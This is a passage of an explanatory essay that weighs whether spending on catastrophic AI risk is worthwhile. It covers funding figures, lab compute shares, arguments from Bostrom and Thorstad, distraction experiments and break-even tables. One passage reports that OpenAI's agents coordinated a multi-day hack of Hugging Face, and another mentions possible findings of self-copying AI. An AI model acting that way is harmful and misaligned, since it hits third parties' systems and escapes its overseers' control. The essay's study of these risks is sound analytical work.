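The rest of the money is harder to count. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the forum LessWrong, finds that nearly all the big funders have been in the field for a long time, so growing public interest in AI hasn't yet brought in many new donors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a £27 million grant programme, funded by governments, companies and charities, for research on making AI follow human intent.

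Companies also spend money on safety, but they disclose little about it. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic's draft prospectus gives no figure for safety research, though the company has said safety got 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. If the July week was typical and both figures cover the same kinds of computing, safety's share was about $360 million in six months.

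AI safety is therefore less neglected than it was, which supports the case for spending the next dollar elsewhere. But the doubling rule assumes a fixed list of projects, and that list may be growing as AI systems become more capable.

### Whether anything useful can be done yet

A critic can accept the estimate of expected loss and still argue for low priority because more effort would achieve too little or cost too much. This is a better argument than pointing to a small probability, because it doesn't require the probability to be small.

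One argument for low priority is that nobody can usefully research the safety of systems that don't exist yet. That argument was more convincing a few years ago. Coefficient Giving mentions that the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents coordinated a several-day hack of the company Hugging Face. Researchers can study that behaviour now, even if future systems behave differently.

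Coefficient Giving also reports that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. It has committed a billion dollars, so it is probably inclined to think so, and a promising project may still do nothing to lower the risk. If people are the scarce resource, extra money may partly go to higher pay for researchers who would have done the work anyway. Coefficient Giving already funds higher salaries so that its grantees can compete for talent.

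The research doesn't have to reduce the risk by much to be worthwhile, though. A cut of 0.002 percentage points would justify Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion. For someone who puts the risk at 0.5%, that is 1/250 of the risk. She can reject the spending only if she thinks the whole field would achieve less than this, or if she knows a much better use for the money.

### What restrictions would give up

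A pause or a ban could delay cures. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this case at its most extreme. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, and supposes that superintelligence would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

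(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would be 33%.

That compares launching now with never launching. A rough calculation for a delay counts the people who would die during it. At 170,000 deaths a day, a one-year pause means about 62 million deaths, or 0.78% of humanity. If superintelligence would have saved them all, the pause has to lower the chance of extinction by 0.78 percentage points to break even. Anyone who puts that chance at 0.5% should oppose the pause, since even removing the entire risk wouldn't make up for the deaths. Bostrom's fuller model gives a similar result: when the initial risk is low, the best policy is to launch as soon as possible, with a delay of a couple of months at most if safety research is advancing very fast.

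For someone below 1%, this is the best available argument against restrictions, but it depends heavily on the cures. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of those deaths during the year, the pause would need to lower the risk by just 0.08 percentage points. Bostrom counts only people alive now, and warns in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors would help decide which timeline is best. Critics also object to the averaging, since the same formula would justify killing 97% of people if the other 3% then lived for 1,400 years, which averages 42 years per person.

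The argument also supports safety work that causes no delay. If a successful launch would give everyone 1,400 more years of life, a failed one would destroy 35 times as many years as it would if people had 40 left. Any given reduction in the risk would therefore be worth 35 times as much.

Companies may be able to make such cuts without slowing down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing between improving its AI, making it safer and serving customers. If the lab takes the extra computing for safety from customers, new capabilities still arrive on the same dates. In the main case, customers give up the equivalent of about 2.1 months of service over 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. In a milder scenario, it falls from 25% to 14%. Both changes roughly halve the underlying hazard, and halving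 a 0.5% risk would give the 0.25-point cut in the example at the start of this section. But Gan had to assume how well safety research works, so the model isn't evidence against the view that it doesn't work at all.

### If later centuries stay dangerous

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the value of survival itself. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a simple model in which every century of human life is worth the same amount, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, forever. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v*/*r*. Lowering this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*. The gain is therefore

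f × r × v/r = f × v

and *r* drops out. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 0.2%. A high risk gives people more to remove, but it also means that humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway.

The gain is much smaller if AI is only one danger among many. Suppose total risk is 20% a century and AI accounts for 0.5 percentage points of it. Halving AI's share raises the chance of survival by 0.25 points, which is worth 0.0025 × *v*/0.2, or about a year and a quarter of human life. If AI were the only danger, the same cut would be worth fifty years. The argument therefore works best for someone who thinks AI is fairly safe but the world faces high risk from other sources.

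People who expect an enormous future reply that the danger is temporary. Thorstad tests this by supposing that the risk per century eventually drops from 20% to 0.01%. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries of human life. That value falls to three centuries of life if the period lasts twenty centuries, and to a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty. He doubts that the drop will come quickly, since new technologies keep creating new dangers. He sets aside the possibility that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by managing the other risks.

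*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that the risk, even if constant, may be far lower than people assume, and that it would be overconfident to give humanity only a tiny chance of surviving for a very long time. Nobody can settle that with evidence. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that correcting three common errors lowers the value of reducing existential risk still further.

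Thorstad's arguments most weaken the case that relies on trillions of future lives. They barely affect the case based on people alive today, because a catastrophe this decade would kill those people whatever happens in 2500. He accepts that reducing the risk may still be valuable, though perhaps not astronomically so.

### Harms that are already happening

Money spent on preventing a possible catastrophe can't go to people who are certainly suffering now. If a health charity can save a life for $5,000, it could save 2 million people with $10 billion. To do as well with the same money, AI safety work would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.025 percentage points, since 2 million is 0.025% of the world's eight billion people. That is a twentieth of the risk for someone who puts it at 0.5%, but it's impossible for someone who puts it at 0.01%, because even eliminating the risk would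 lower it by only 0.01 points.

This is a much stricter standard than governments normally use. An agency that pays up to $14.2 million per death averted could spend the same $10 billion on a programme expected to save as few as about 700 lives. The charity's donors can therefore reasonably reject a safety programme that a transport department would be right to fund.

Richards and colleagues, like other critics who put AI's present harms first, fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee also warned against letting exaggerated fears distract policymakers, but added that catastrophic risks can't be ruled out and lack early-warning signs.

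In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks and benefits of AI.

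The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, which people still rated as more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, which fits the distraction theory but was just short of statistical significance after correcting for multiple hypotheses. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop.

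Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or fake videos, at least right after seeing five headlines. But a minister who worries equally about two problems still has to divide one budget and one team of officials between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

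The claim about institutions needs its own evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one version, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment and so distracts from present harms. It suggests, as a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. It also questions why more investment would stop anyone from addressing present harms.

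Funders have to choose between spending on present harms and spending on a possible catastrophe, whether or not talk about one distracts from the other. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding its grants for global health and farm animals in the same year as its AI grants, but it could have given the AI money to health instead. One rich donor's budget also doesn't show what a government with a fixed budget would do.

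### Several catastrophes at once

When remedies are expensive, it isn't enough to compare each danger with the cost of averting it. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, give an example with two catastrophes, each certain to halve future consumption unless averted. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, now and in the future. People would give up as much as 40% to avert one while the other still threatens, so each project seems worthwhile on its own.

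In the model, extra consumption matters more to people the less they have. Welfare is −(1/*now* + 1/*later*), where *now* and *later* are consumption in the two periods. It is always negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

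Averting both catastrophes is better than doing nothing, but averting only one is best. Paying for one project leaves people poorer, so the second sacrifice hurts more. They would give up 60% of consumption to avert both, not 80%.

Dealing with the worst danger first can also go wrong. Martin and Pindyck describe three catastrophes, of which the first has by far the best ratio of benefit to cost. Society should avert that one if it could avert only one, but the best plan overall is to avert the second and third and leave the first alone.

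Martin and Pindyck find that a second danger raises what people should pay to avert the first, from 33% to 40% in their example, because their catastrophes leave survivors who are poorer and have greater need of what remains. In Thorstad's model, other dangers have the opposite effect, because if one of them causes extinction, nobody is left to benefit from having avoided the first.

All this matters for measures that would cost a noticeable share of national income, such as a long halt to AI development, but it matters little for research. A billion dollars is about a thirty-thousandth of US output, and Martin and Pindyck accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small projects, provided there aren't too many of them.

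### Paying to find out

A cheap study can be worthwhile even when the expensive measure it might lead to isn't. In the earlier invented example, the restrictions cost 300 units and halve the risk of losing 10,000, so they are worth their cost only if that risk is above 6%.

Suppose an official puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.5%. She thinks advanced AI has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of being a dangerous kind of technology, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If she has to decide now, restrictions would save an expected 25 units but lose 300, so she rejects them.

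Suppose a study could tell her for certain which kind of technology it is. If it's dangerous, restrictions save 500 units and cost 300, for a net gain of 200. She thinks there is a one in twenty chance of that result, so the study is worth up to 10 units. Astronomers did something similar with 2024 YR4 when they paid for observations long before anyone considered paying for a spacecraft.

A bad study may be worth nothing, because information has this kind of value only if it could change what somebody does. Suppose the study detects only half of the dangerous cases and raises a false alarm in a tenth of the harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance that the technology is dangerous would be 21%, and the risk of catastrophe would be 2.1%. That is four times her original estimate but still well below 6%, so she would reject restrictions whatever the study found.

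That is a problem for AI monitoring. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration saw only about a 1% chance of an alarming finding about self-copying AI by 2030. Such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe only to about 1%, so they still wouldn't support these restrictions. But it would change their minds about the example's research programme, which costs 5 units, removes a tenth of the risk and is worth funding if the risk is above 0.5%. At a 1% risk, the programme's net benefit is 5 units, so a 1% chance of the finding makes testing for it worth 0.05 units. The sceptics should pay for the tests if they cost less than that, which is a hundredth of the programme's cost.

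Information also has to arrive in time. Gan cites one economic model in which society adopts a technology gradually because it learns about the risks over time, and another in which people learn by using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption. Which model fits AI better depends on whether early failures are small enough to learn from.

### Which measures need which probability

The table below gives rough break-even probabilities for several measures. The costs and effects are illustrative, since nobody knows how much of the risk any of these measures would remove. The government column uses the US value of a statistical life and counts only American lives. The donor column counts everyone alive and assumes the money could otherwise save one life per $5,000. The harm from a pause is the deaths of people waiting for cures, so it is the same in both columns.

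| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Government: worthwhile above | Donor: worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $100 million | 1% | 0.0002% | 0.025% |
| Audits of developers | $5 billion | 5% | 0.002% | 0.25% |
| Safety research | $10 billion | 1% | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| One-year pause, if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 6.2 million lives | 50% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| One-year pause, if AI would prevent all deaths | 62 million lives | 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

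In the first three rows, changing the alternative use of the money changes the threshold more than a hundredfold. The share of the risk removed matters almost as much. If research removed a tenth of the risk instead of a hundredth, a donor should support it when the risk is above 0.25%. If the more costly pause removed only a tenth, the risk would have to be about 7.8% to justify it. Incident reporting and audits also produce information that could improve later decisions. The table leaves out this benefit, so their true thresholds are probably lower.

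The value of a pause also depends on its timing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a period of rapid progress in a scenario far more dangerous than most sceptics would accept. Pausing for a month at the start removes 0.117 of the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks), or 0.255 if the lab moves its research computing into safety during the pause. A later pause helps less, and after about 16 months a pause makes things worse, because the existing system is already dangerous and little risk remains for new knowledge to reduce. Bostrom recommends moving quickly to advanced AI and pausing briefly before full deployment, and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A pause that raised the risk of catastrophe would be unjustified however likely catastrophe was.

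The probability to compare with the table is the risk that a measure could reduce. A pause in 2027 would probably do little about a danger that first appears in 2080, so the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is too high. Their 0.03% for extinction by 2050 is closer to the right figure. It is high enough to justify all three of the cheaper measures if a government pays, but only incident reporting if the donor pays. It is too low to justify either pause. The AI experts' 1.1% by 2050 would also justify audits if the donor pays, and the pause if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths.
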